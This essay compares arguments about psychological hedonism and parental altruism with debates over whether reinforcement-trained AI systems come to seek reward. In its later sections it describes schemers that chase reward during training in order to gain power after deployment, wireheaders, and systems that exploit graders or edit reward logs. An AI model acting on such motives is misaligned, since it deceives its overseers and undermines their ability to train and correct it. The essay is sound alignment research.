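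Hedonists who give this reply also have to explain why the thought of the machine is painful. Someone who imagines plugging in might be horrified at never seeing their children again, even though they would seem to see them every day and would never suspect that anything was wrong. The thought is painful only if they want to see their real children. Hedonists usually say that such a desire is a means to some later pleasure, but the machine would provide all of those pleasures. The only hedonic motive left for refusing is the pain of the thought itself. As with Carruthers's common currency, that pain could determine the person's choice without being what the choice is about.

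The philosopher John Lemos also thinks Nozick's experience machine argument withstands Sober and Wilson's criticism. He considers it a better argument against psychological hedonism than their evolutionary one, which he finds too weak as it stands. He also defends it against Matthew Silverstein, who argued that even the desire to stay in touch with reality comes from pleasure, because pleasure shapes all our desires. Silverstein may be right about how people acquire this desire, but if it now leads them to turn down a more pleasant life, then pleasure isn't all they want, as Garson's distinction between two kinds of hedonism shows.

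### What people say about plugging in

Most people do refuse to plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of the participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers refused, as did 71% in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seemed not to accept the terms of Nozick's thought experiment. Some, for example, worried that the machine would break down, which might well lead a hedonist to refuse too.

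Another explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking people to imagine that they were already on the machine and could return to real life. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13% chose reality, which is the figure the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. When he told them nothing about their real lives except that they were different, 54% chose to leave the machine. When he said that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did.

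Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half her life on the machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. Fifty-five percent of respondents chose the machine for her.

These results weaken the argument that contact with reality makes everyone's life better, since people's preferences depend so much on where they start. They give much less support to psychological hedonism, which has to explain every choice. About half of De Brigard's participants would leave a pleasant life on the machine for a real one they knew almost nothing about. A preference for the status quo isn't a desire for pleasure, unless people stick with what they have because they find change upsetting. The result about the stranger provides little evidence about either theory of motives, because the participants weren't choosing for themselves.

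Some participants refused to go on the machine because of responsibilities to others, and one philosopher wrote that he couldn't ignore his husband and son. Moral reasons like these are a distraction in a study of what makes a life go well for the person living it, but in a study of motives, hedonists need to explain them. A hedonist can say that these people wanted to avoid feeling guilty, but they would have felt no guilt once they were on the machine.

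The main weakness of all this evidence is that nobody had to make the choice. The surveys rely on people's ability to predict what would motivate them, and people who say they would refuse endless pleasure might change their minds if they had the machine in front of them.

### Rats that chose stimulation over food

Animals have faced a crude version of the choice. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current into certain parts of their brains. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one lever for this stimulation and another for food. The rats could get food only during a short session each day, so time spent on stimulation left less time to eat. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed almost entirely for stimulation and ate too little to survive.

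A hedonistic parent has a similar vulnerability. If the child's safety matters to the parent only because it brings relief, anything that brings relief more easily threatens the child. Drugs are the closest human equivalent of the rats' lever, and addicted parents sometimes neglect their children.

But the experiment doesn't show that the rats wanted pleasure. Animals can want something without liking it, so the current may have given the rats an urge to press without much enjoyment. The experiment also doesn't show that a direct desire would have been safer. The hungry rats may have wanted food for its own sake, but their urge to press was stronger. A strong enough rival desire could likewise override a parent's ultimate desire for a child's welfare, so having a second motive protects the child only if that motive is strong enough. And wild rats never had electrodes in their brains, so natural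 selection had no opportunity to favor rats that could resist the current.

### Warnings that don't hurt

The surgeon Paul Brand found evidence that favors the other side. He treated people with leprosy, which destroys the nerves that carry pain. Many of his patients lost fingers and toes, and Brand came to believe that most of the damage was from ordinary injuries they didn't feel. A patient might grip a tool until it cut into his hand, or walk for miles on a wounded foot.

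Brand and his colleagues tried to build a replacement for pain, as he and Philip Yancey describe in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993). They put pressure sensors in gloves and socks and connected them to a device that made a sound when the pressure became dangerous. The patients understood what the sound meant and had good reason to want to keep their hands. But they often ignored it when they were busy, and warning lights worked no better.

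The team then replaced the sound with an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling. The shock got the patients' attention, but when they wanted to do something that would set it off, they switched off the device, did the job, and switched it on again. Brand eventually gave up on the project. He concluded that a warning had to hurt, and that the patient must not be able to turn it off.

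The failure of the sounds and lights bears on the main uncertainty in Sober and Wilson's argument, which is whether a direct desire would move a parent as dependably as distress does. Brand's patients knew they were being injured and wanted not to be, but this was often not enough to make them act. If parents were like this, the numbers in the second row of the earlier calculation would be closer to the truth, and a parent moved by distress would be more reliable than one moved by a desire without feeling behind it.

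There are several reasons not to apply this directly to parents. The sensors were fragile, and people learn to ignore unreliable alarms. It is also much easier to put off relieving a little too much pressure on a hand than rescuing a child under the ice. Sober and Wilson already expected pain to be the better design for injuries to one's own body, such as burned fingers. Brand's patients had lost a system that evolved to protect their hands, and could replace it only with general knowledge and a general wish to stay healthy. An evolved desire for a child's welfare might be much stronger than that general wish, and might come with strong feelings of its own.

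The failure of the shocks is a reason to doubt that a hedonistic parent would reliably care for a child. The shocks hurt, but they led patients to protect their hands only when avoiding injury was the easiest way to avoid pain. Once there was an easier way, the patients took it, much as the low-empathy students left Elaine when they could. Parents can't switch off their distress at a baby's crying, but a parent who wanted only to stop feeling it could often do so by closing the bedroom door.

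## Confusing what a motive evolved for with what it aims at

Several popular arguments about human nature go wrong by confusing a motive's evolutionary function with its aim. A parent's distress at a baby's crying presumably evolved to get the baby looked after, but it no longer serves that function when the parent closes the bedroom door on the baby.

### Why a warbler flies south and a gull removes eggshells

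In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of August 25. He gave four answers. Warblers eat insects, so this one would have starved if it had stayed for the winter. It had inherited a disposition to migrate, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacked. The days had become short enough to make it ready to leave, and a mass of cold air arrived that day.

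The short days and the cold air are proximate causes, which acted on that particular bird. The winter food shortage and the inherited disposition are evolutionary causes, which explain how warblers came to respond to short days. Mayr called evolutionary causes "ultimate causes," but they are unrelated to ultimate desires.

Mayr thought biologists often argued needlessly because they treated the two kinds of answer as rivals. Early writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Jacques Loeb objected that even the youngest tadpole, which can't live on land, will grow legs if it eats thyroid gland. His observation helps explain how legs grow, but it doesn't compete with an explanation of why frogs evolved them. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, ask whether Mayr's distinction is still useful. Niche Construction's *The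 evolutionary significance of proximate causes* criticizes him for separating the two kinds of cause too strictly, but accepts that they answer different questions.

In 1963 the zoologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished two pairs of questions about behavior. The first pair is what mechanism produces a behavior and how that mechanism develops in the individual. The second is how the behavior helps animals survive and reproduce, and how it evolved. Tinbergen studied one example in black-headed gulls. Shortly after a chick hatches, the parent carries the empty eggshell away from the nest.

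| Question | Answer for eggshell removal |
|---|---|
| What produces it? | mainly the sight of a thin-edged object near the nest |
| How does it develop? | as an instinct, which learning seems to adjust |
| How does it help? | it makes the brood harder for predators to find |
| How did it evolve? | probably through selection for camouflage, since kittiwakes, which rely little on camouflage, don't do it |

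Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962), in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull*, tested the function of removing eggshells by laying out eggs for predators to find. The University of Oxford's silent film about the experiments, *Eggshell removal in Black-headed Gull, Colour Silent Print, Tinbergen*, gives the results of one test. The researchers laid out equal numbers of eggs with and without an empty shell about 10 centimeters away. Crows and herring gulls found 39 of the eggs with a shell nearby, but only 13 of those without.

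None of this implies that the gull wants to hide its chicks. Gulls also remove many objects that look nothing like eggshells, and do so well before they have laid any eggs. Mayr called an animal's behavior purposive, but he meant only that a genetic program controls it, and he called a programmed computer purposive in the same sense. He added that natural selection itself has no purpose.

### From selfish genes to selfish people

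The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Stich quotes this when discussing evolutionary altruism, which is behavior that reduces the actor's own fitness. Some biologists doubt that such altruism can evolve, because we might expect selection to remove any genes that promote it. But a hypocrite misrepresents their motives, so Ghiselin's remark also suggests that people who seem kind are secretly looking after themselves.

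Even if the biologists are right, that conclusion doesn't follow, because evolutionary altruism doesn't depend on motives. Suppose that one person rescues their own child and survives, while another rescues a stranger's child but drowns before having any children. Each could have either motive:

| | Ultimately wants the child to be safe | Ultimately wants their own distress to end |
|---|---|---|
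| Saves their own child and survives | psychological altruism only | neither kind of altruism |
| Saves a stranger's child and drowns | both kinds of altruism | evolutionary altruism only |

If evolutionary altruism never evolved, we might expect few rescues like those in the bottom row. But that would be no evidence about which of the two motives the parents in the top row have.

Biologists who believe in human kindness can make a similar mistake. Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene* that people can cultivate disinterested altruism because they alone can "rebel against the tyranny of selfish replicators." Rosas argues in *Beyond the Sociobiological Dilemma* (2007) that altruism would be a rebellion only if selfish genes naturally produced selfish people. Parents who love their children aren't rebelling against their genes, since their care helps spread those genes.

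Kindness to strangers is harder to explain, but the biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 how it could benefit the kind person. People gain from cooperating and need reliable partners. Someone who helps only after calculating the benefit might cheat when cheating would benefit them more, so others have reason to avoid them. Rosas concludes that selection could favor people who care about others for their own sake, because others would choose them as partners.

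This conclusion is a little too strong. Partners need someone dependable, and a hedonist who always expected to feel guilty about cheating might be as dependable as an altruist. But neither would be trying to gain from future cooperation, even though that gain would explain why their motives spread.

### From reproduction to a desire for descendants

Natural selection presumably gave people a desire for sex because those with that desire left more descendants. It doesn't follow that descendants are what people really want from sex. A couple using contraception want to have sex and are trying not to have a child, so they can't want sex solely as a means to having children.

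John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that organisms execute adaptations and do not try to maximize their fitness. Selection leaves animals with mechanisms that helped their ancestors reproduce. These mechanisms can keep working the same way after circumstances change, even if they no longer help the animals reproduce. People can make the same mistake about AI by assuming that a system trained with reward must want reward.

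People who use contraception may still want children. Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, lists separate desires for sex, having children and taking care of them, and thinks people have each for its own sake. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which all but 22% of respondents had or wanted children. But a desire for children isn't a desire for genetic fitness. Someone who wanted only to spread their genes would have no reason to adopt an unrelated baby.

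### Is fitness what evolution optimizes?

Sotala was responding to people who argue that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness but humans ended up pursuing other things, so an AI trained for one goal may also end up pursuing another. Sotala thinks the premise about evolution is misleading, because selection favors particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favors them.

To illustrate this, Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones. Their color depends on a single gene. Light moths have two copies of the light version, dark moths have two copies of the dark version, and intermediate moths have one of each. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate moths and half of the dark ones. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies of the gene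 to the next generation.

| Version of the gene | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures show how strongly. The light version has the higher fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. Birds ate more light moths than dark ones when soot blackened English cities, and more dark moths than light ones once the air was cleaner.

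Selection doesn't always raise a population's average fitness either. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbors, which weaken and die. Trees then replace the bushes, but they shade each other and grow trunks with energy that could have gone into fruit, so on average they have fewer offspring than the bushes had.

In a reply to the post, leogao accepts most of these facts but thinks the breeder is a poor comparison. The breeder chooses a color, and that choice determines which moths reproduce. In nature, a color becomes more common because it helps moths survive and reproduce. This explains why selection favored light moths at one time and dark moths at another, so leogao finds it reasonable to say that selection optimizes for something closer to survival and reproduction than to any color.

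The reply is right about what explains the changes in color. But Sotala is right that "optimizing for fitness" can misleadingly suggest that evolution has a fixed target. Which description we prefer makes little difference to the question of what people want. Even if fitness is evolution's objective in leogao's sense, it doesn't follow that any organism wants it, and leogao doesn't claim that it does.

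Sotala and leogao also differ over how much human behavior has changed. Sotala argues that people weighed children against other things long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, fieldworkers recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. In leogao's view, people still have the drives they evolved with, but these drives now lead to fewer children than they used to. The two claims are compatible, and both fit the view that people want particular things such as sex and children. If people wanted fitness itself, we would expect them to have changed their behavior to keep it high.

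### From a feeling in the mechanism to a desire for the feeling

Feelings seem to be part of the mechanism that makes people respond to babies. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* found that the brains of adults who weren't parents responded differently to babies' cries than to adults' cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds. The differences appeared in areas involved in hearing, emotion and movement. The researchers propose that this early activity helps people respond before they are consciously aware of the cry.

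When a parent gets up in the night, an unpleasant feeling can help to produce the action without being what the parent hopes to change, as with fear of a tiger. A hedonist might conclude that the parent is really trying to get rid of the feeling. But brain areas involved in movement are part of the same response, and nobody would conclude that the parent gets up to activate them.

Feelings differ from brain activity in that people often want to feel better but rarely want to activate a particular part of their brain. The hedonist's conclusion could therefore be true, but the fact that a feeling was involved is not enough to support it.

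It would be equally mistaken to infer that because distress evolved to protect children, parents who act on it must be acting for the child. A parent who ultimately wants only to stop feeling distressed has a self-interested motive, even if that motive became common because it kept babies alive.

### Do Sober and Wilson make the same mistake?

Sober and Wilson think selection would have made parents want their children's welfare for its own sake. Their argument begins with the function of parental care and ends with a conclusion about what parents want, so it may sound like inferring that people want descendants because their desires evolved to produce them.

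But they don't assume that a desire's function is also its object. They compare three designs that all have the same function, and choose between them mainly by how reliable they are. In discussing burned fingers, for example, they conclude that people want to avoid pain for its own sake, even though pain evolved because it protects the body. If they had inferred the object of the desire from its function, they would have concluded that people want to avoid injury.

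Their argument raises the question of whether selection should favor a desire for fitness itself. A child's welfare contributes to a parent's fitness, so a desire for fitness would seem even more direct than a desire for the child's welfare. Sober and Wilson can reasonably answer that a desire for fitness would fail their detection condition, since parents are much better at telling whether a child is ill than at judging how an action will affect the number of their descendants.

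The inference can also go wrong because it depends on knowing which problems selection had to solve. Gulls, for example, are slower to remove eggshells than oystercatchers and ringed plovers, though someone who knew only that eggshells attract predators would expect gulls to remove them at once. Ehrlich, Dobkin and Wheye (1988), in *Empty Shells*, explain that gulls nest in colonies, where some eat their neighbors' newly hatched chicks. Parents apparently do better to stay until their chicks are dry, when other gulls are less likely to eat them. Oystercatchers and plovers nest alone and don't face this danger.

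Sober and Wilson could have overlooked something similar about parents. Mayr warned that even lines of animals under the same selection pressure respond at different rates and with different side effects, and that biologists can predict neither. An argument about good design can make it more or less probable that people have a motive, but we need other evidence to find out whether they do.

### Changing one thing at a time

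Tinbergen's group tested how gulls distinguish an eggshell from an egg by varying the differences between the two. Gulls normally roll a stray egg back into the nest. According to the University of Oxford film, they also rolled in a shell filled with plaster, so the missing end couldn't be what makes them remove shells. They treated an emptied egg as an egg too, so lightness wasn't enough to trigger removal. When the experimenters added a thin edge to an empty egg, a gull hesitated between rolling it in and removing it. When they put a piece of lead inside an ordinary shell, gulls nibbled at the shell but left it where it was. This response to weight keeps a gull from carrying off a chick that is still in its shell.

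The same method can separate the possible goals of a parent. A rescue normally makes the child safe, relieves the parent's distress and helps to preserve the parent's genes. A test has to change one of these outcomes while keeping the others as they were:

| What changes | Who would lose their reason to help |
|---|---|
| the parent can get the same relief without helping | someone who ultimately wants only relief |
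| the child will be equally safe without the parent's help | someone who ultimately wants only the child's safety |
| helping will do nothing to preserve the parent's genes | someone who ultimately wants only to pass on their genes |

Batson's experiments used the first kind of change with strangers, but unlike the tests on gulls, they depended on the participants' beliefs about how to get relief.

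Adoption is some evidence that parents don't care for children as a means of passing on their genes, since parents who adopt an unrelated child know that caring for the child won't do this. But adoption can't show whether they ultimately want the child to be safe or want relief from their own distress, since an adopted child's danger can be as painful to them as a biological child's.

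## Does the argument carry over to reinforcement learning?

An AI system that has learned to write software might be motivated to write code that it expects to work, or code that it expects its grader to reward. Both motives usually lead to the same code, much as altruistic and hedonistic parents usually rescue their children in the same situations. Sober and Wilson compared how reliably each of the parents' motives would produce the behavior that selection favors, and we can compare how reliably each of the AI's motives would produce the behavior that training favors.

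### How reward changes a policy

A policy is the part of an AI system that turns what the system observes into probabilities of actions. In modern systems, it is a neural network with many adjustable parameters. In the simplest training methods, called policy gradients, the system attempts a task many times, and a grader (a person or another program) gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make actions from high-scoring attempts more probable in similar situations and actions from low-scoring attempts less probable. This strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the high-scoring actions. The network usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, so it can learn to get high rewards without representing reward.

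### Turner's argument that reward need not become a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward builds up ways of thinking in a system but doesn't usually become what the system wants. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater," because "reward" sounds like something anyone would want. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later discover what the button does, but its past thoughts were about trash, so training hasn't given it a tendency to seek the button. If it wants the trash put away, it even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing the button would train it to do that instead of collecting trash.

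This resembles Garson's reinforcement hedonism, in which a father's pleasant evenings with his daughter strengthen his desire for her to be safe. The father need not want the pleasure that strengthens his desire, just as the robot need not want its reward.

Turner accepts that some systems could come to want reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the other thoughts that led them to eat it. But Turner sees no reason to expect such thoughts early in training. Nobody expects a robot that works in a blue room to put trash away in order to see a blue wall, though it could equally well come to do so.

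One objection is that training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for fitness without producing creatures that want fitness. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favors seeking reward, the goal or red objects. This is right, but only if reward and the goal always go together.

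Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume very thorough exploration. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real systems can't try everything, because some actions would destroy them.

Turner also cites the example of people, who seem to learn partly by reinforcement but come to care about things like their dogs, and mostly don't try to stimulate their own reward circuits. However, Turner thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Turner expects intelligent systems to care about reward to some extent, though not as their main goal.

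### How much people can tell us about trained systems

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, AI researcher Richard Ngo partly agrees with Turner. Ngo expects reward to be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and, unlike text or video, is not something systems observe directly. People similarly find it easier to care about their children than about their genes. But Ngo thinks Turner goes too far in dismissing reward-seeking, since training does reinforce systems for earning reward.

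Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied to Ngo that AI systems will understand the idea of reward during training, whereas our ancestors knew nothing about genes. He added that people can want things they will never observe, such as a legacy after their death. Ajeya Cotra, whose work Ngo was criticizing, estimated about a 50% chance that a system would care about some version of reward.

Christiano also thinks people are weak evidence about AI. People got their motives only partly by learning from reward. Natural selection also shaped the brain's reward circuits, and it could have favored whichever circuits led people to care about external things. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain, makes a similar distinction between evolution and learning within a lifetime. He points out that people seek revenge because they crave it, not because they have learned that it is useful.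 An AI company usually rewards success at some task, and nothing like millions of generations of selection has adjusted that reward to make the AI care about the outcome.

Turner and Christiano disagree about how likely people would be to care about external things if learning from reward usually produced reward-seekers. If the chance were 80%, the fact that people do care could multiply the odds of Turner's view by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. Christiano uses 1.25 as an illustration and thinks the real factor is smaller. Turner put the chance at about 20%, which allows a factor of up to 5. Someone who began with even odds would end up giving Turner's view a probability of at most 56% with a factor of 1.25, or 83% with a factor of 5.

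Turner's estimate is low partly because of doubts that selection favored people who care about external things. Turner imagines an ancestor who cares only about the good feelings from eating bread or watching a son's birth. If the best way to get these feelings is to do the things that produce them, it isn't clear why this person would leave fewer descendants. Vivek Hebbar, another participant, asks whether such a person would die for their children when that would increase their fitness. Turner thinks probably not, and counts this as modest evidence that selection did favor caring about the children themselves.

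The ancestor in Turner's argument is the hedonistic parent again, so the debate about parents affects how much Turner's evidence from humans shows about AI. If Sober and Wilson are right, natural selection strongly favored concern for external things, so human concern is little evidence of what learning from reward does by itself. If a hedonistic parent would have done just as well, selection explains that concern less well, and learning becomes a better explanation.

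### Systems that learn to follow reward

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy gradients, in which the training algorithm doesn't plan ahead using a model of the world. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that this limit isn't enough, because an algorithm that doesn't plan can produce a system that does. For example, natural selection doesn't plan, but it produced people who plan several moves ahead at Go.

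Gwern describes a game with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If someone then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one, because it learned an action, not a way of finding reward. The result could differ for a network that has a memory, receives a record of its past rewards, and is trained while the reward switches levers from time to time. If the reward switches again after training stops, this network might change levers after about five failed pulls, even though its parameters no longer change.

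The second network does follow the reward. It had to learn to, because the rewarded lever kept moving and only the record of rewards showed where it was. Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The lever game can't test for that, because it has no outcome separate from the reward.

A system that explicitly plans to get high rewards seems a clearer case, but *Reward Function Design* points out that such systems generally judge their plans by a learned estimate of reward, without consulting the reward function itself. Training makes the estimate accurate in familiar situations, but it can be inaccurate in new ones, which inventive plans usually create. People also plan, but one person who commented on Gwern's argument said they would refuse to leave their family for an experience machine.

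### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a framework that can accommodate both Turner's systems and Gwern's. They define a motivation as something that favors actions the system expects to lead to a certain result. They use the term to predict behavior, and don't assume that the network contains anything like a human desire. They expect training to strengthen a motivation to the extent that the motivation leads to behavior that causes it to be strengthened.

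Their main example is a system that writes code. Its reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a reward model, a program that rates the answers. The causes form a chain:

tests passed and reward-model score → reward → motivation grows stronger → motivation has influence in deployment

Deployment is when people use the system. To predict how well a motivation will do, we work out how a system with that motivation would act, then trace the chain of effects. A system that wants only to pass correct tests does fairly well, but it would do better if it also passed tests that contain mistakes and wrote the kind of answers the reward model scores highly.

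Training can strengthen a motivation even if the thing the system wants has no effect on selection. Suppose a system wants a log file to show a high reward, and the training algorithm doesn't use the log file. If the system's best option is to pass more tests, both the logged number and the real reward go up, so training strengthens the motivation. If the system can edit the log file directly, the real reward doesn't change, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris summarize this as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for," but that holds only if the system pursues the correlate in a way that also affects selection.

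They describe three kinds of motivation that could earn as much reward as possible:

| Kind | What the system ultimately seeks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | influence in deployment, or a close cause of it | high reward |
| Schemer | something that influence in deployment would help bring about | as many paperclips as possible in the long run |
| Kludge | a mixture of things that together lead to high reward | passing tests, and pleasing the reward model |

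An ordinary reward-seeker is a fitness-seeker. A schemer may pursue reward just as hard during training, but only as a means to its long-term goal. The three could therefore behave alike in training but very differently afterward, when a schemer might see a chance to gain power.

Selection on behavior doesn't favor one motivation over another when both lead to the same behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit priors" for the other factors that make one motivation more likely than another. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits, which would favor fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming, which also makes schemers more likely. But a schemer has to work out that reward will serve its goal, and training may favor systems that skip this step. A schemer could also lose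 its original goal during training and keep pursuing reward, just as Stich's runner Tom still wanted to run after he gave up on the Olympics.

Schulz argues that a hedonistic parent needs the same kind of extra step, because they have to connect the child's rescue with the parent's own feelings. Skipping that step leaves a parent who cares about the child, whereas in training it leaves a system that cares about reward.

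### Reward takes the place of the child's welfare

A child's survival is a cause of selection, because surviving children can pass on their parent's genes. The parent's distress is a side effect of the danger to the child, and relieving it helps to spread those genes only if the parent relieves it by helping the child. A hedonistic parent is therefore in much the same position as the system that wants a high number in the log file. The parent can relieve the distress by closing the bedroom door on a crying baby, just as the system can get a high number by editing the file.

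Mallen and Shlegeris describe an even closer counterpart, which they call a "wireheader." It cares about patterns of activity inside its own network that training has linked to selection. They compare these patterns to human happiness. A wireheader would choose to enter an experience machine.

In training, whether a system's code works affects selection only through the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris note that reward screens off the system's actions from its influence in deployment. Once we know what reward an attempt earned, whether the code really worked makes no further difference to the update. Working code is only a guide to reward, as depth was a guide to oxygen for the bacterium. So a system that wants its code to work is not a close counterpart of the parent who wants the child to be safe, even though both care about an external outcome.

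Sober and Wilson's Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle therefore seems to favor opposite kinds of motive in the two cases. This is an inference from the causal graph, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't mention the principle.

| | Parental care | Training a system to write code |
|---|---|---|
| What selection depends on | whether the child survives | the reward |
| An imperfect guide to it | the parent's distress | whether the code works |
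| Direct design | wants the child to be safe | seeks reward |
| Indirect design | wants relief from distress | wants the code to work |

The direct design can do better when the grader's verdicts are hard to predict. In an invented example, a system chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer on each of 100 tasks, and the grader mistakenly rewards the incorrect answer on 10 of them. A system that wants to be correct, and can identify the correct answer 95% of the time, earns reward on 86 tasks on average: 85.5 of the 90 that the grader marks correctly, and 0.5 of the other 10, where its mistakes match the grader's. A reward-seeker that predicts the grader's verdict 95% of the time earns reward on 95. But if it could predict the verdict only 80% of the time, it would earn reward on 80, and training would favor the system that wants to be correct.

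This calculation assumes that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the grader's. If the grader is a similar AI system, an incorrect answer that looks right to one may also look right to the other. The system's opinion then helps predict the reward even when we already know whether the answer is correct, so the principle's screening-off condition fails. A system that gave the answer it believed was correct would get more reward than the calculation implies, and the reward-seeker's advantage would shrink.

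The reversal does not depend on pleasure, since a system can seek reward without feeling anything. The closest human counterpart to a reward-seeker would be a person who wanted fitness itself, a desire that fails the principle's detection condition. An AI system, by contrast, may be able to predict how its code will be graded as accurately as it can tell whether the code works, especially if it can see the tests.

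Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) applies the same reasoning one step further along the chain. In many training methods, each action grows stronger or weaker according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it:

return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after that, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Reward affects selection only through return. Redwood Research concludes that training can favor a system that seeks a high return on each action over one that seeks a high reward for the whole attempt. With language models, developers usually give a single reward at the end, in which case the two systems behave the same way. So even if the principle favors the direct design, the motive it favors need not be a desire for reward in the ordinary sense.

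### What could keep a system from seeking reward

The principle compares motives that are all available and require similar resources. Several things could prevent training from producing a reward-seeker, even if one would get more reward.

A system with no concept of reward can't seek it. Turner's robot was in this position early in training, and so are most animals. Language models are different because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo any. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws the argument that a system would acquire other goals before it knew what reward was. Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely since 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. Having the concept also isn't enough to satisfy the principle's detection condition, since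 a system might understand reward in general but be unable to predict what a particular grader will reward.

Accurate grading would remove most of the reward-seeker's advantage. If the grader in the example made a mistake on only 1 task in 1,000, the system that wants to be correct would earn reward on 94.9% of tasks, compared with 95% for the reward-seeker. A slight disadvantage in some other respect could easily outweigh that difference. Christiano doubts that grading will be so accurate. He points out that several steps lie between doing a task and earning a reward, including persuading people that the task is done, and he expects training to include many cases in which a system does one without the other. Mallen and Shlegeris expect accurate grading to become harder as companies train systems on more difficult tasks.

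Developers can also narrow the gap by changing their instructions. If they tell the system to pass the tests by any means, a system that follows instructions will earn as much reward as one that exploits the tests for its own reasons. Mallen and Shlegeris mention this technique, called inoculation prompting, as a way to help a tendency to follow instructions survive training.

Reward can strengthen only what a system actually does, so reward-seeking also has to occur before training can favor it. Suppose that a single parameter controls the probability *p* that a system approaches a task by thinking about its reward. If that approach earns *R*₁ on average and the alternative earns *R*₀, a simple policy gradient changes the parameter at a rate proportional to:

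*p*(1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀)

In the example, *R*₁ − *R*₀ is 0.95 − 0.86, or 0.09. But if the system thinks about reward in only one attempt in a million, the parameter changes 250,000 times more slowly than if it did so in half of them. In a short training run, the system might never think about reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without discovering ways to exploit their graders that would have earned more reward. A system could also try such an exploit early on, be penalized for doing it clumsily, and never try a subtler version.

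What a system ends up learning can therefore depend heavily on which strategies it tries first. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics." A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits from imitating human writing, and people who write code mostly want it to work. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which even strong evidence may not make a hypothesis likely if it was very improbable to begin with. They expect the influence of imitation to decline as companies use more reinforcement learning.

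Training on many kinds of tasks could make up for a low starting probability of reasoning about reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) models a system that can approach each task either by reasoning about reward or by using skills specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice, and what the system learns on one task partly carries over to similar ones. With a single task, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it works better from the start and the specific skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it improves much faster. With many tasks, training on every one of them strengthens it. In the simulations, the rarer reasoning about reward was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be for it to dominate. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the required number of tasks by roughly the same factor.

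These results assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as specific skills do. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments with language models to check them. Still, there is reason to think a general motive would work better across varied tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a system facing an unfamiliar task may have no suitable habit but may still be able to work out what the grader will reward. Piccinini and Schulz similarly expect desires to replace reflexes when the right way to help others varies a lot.

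A system could also get most of the benefit without reward becoming its main goal. Suppose the system that wants to be correct also learns a few habits that catch 8 of the grader's 10 mistakes and are never triggered when the grader is right. It would then earn reward on 93.6 of the 100 tasks, so the reward-seeker's advantage would fall from 9 tasks to 1.4. Such a system is the counterpart of Sober and Wilson's pluralistic parent. Mallen and Shlegeris allow for this possibility, in which the motivation that developers intended produces most of the behavior and some unintended ones cover the cases where it would miss out on reward.

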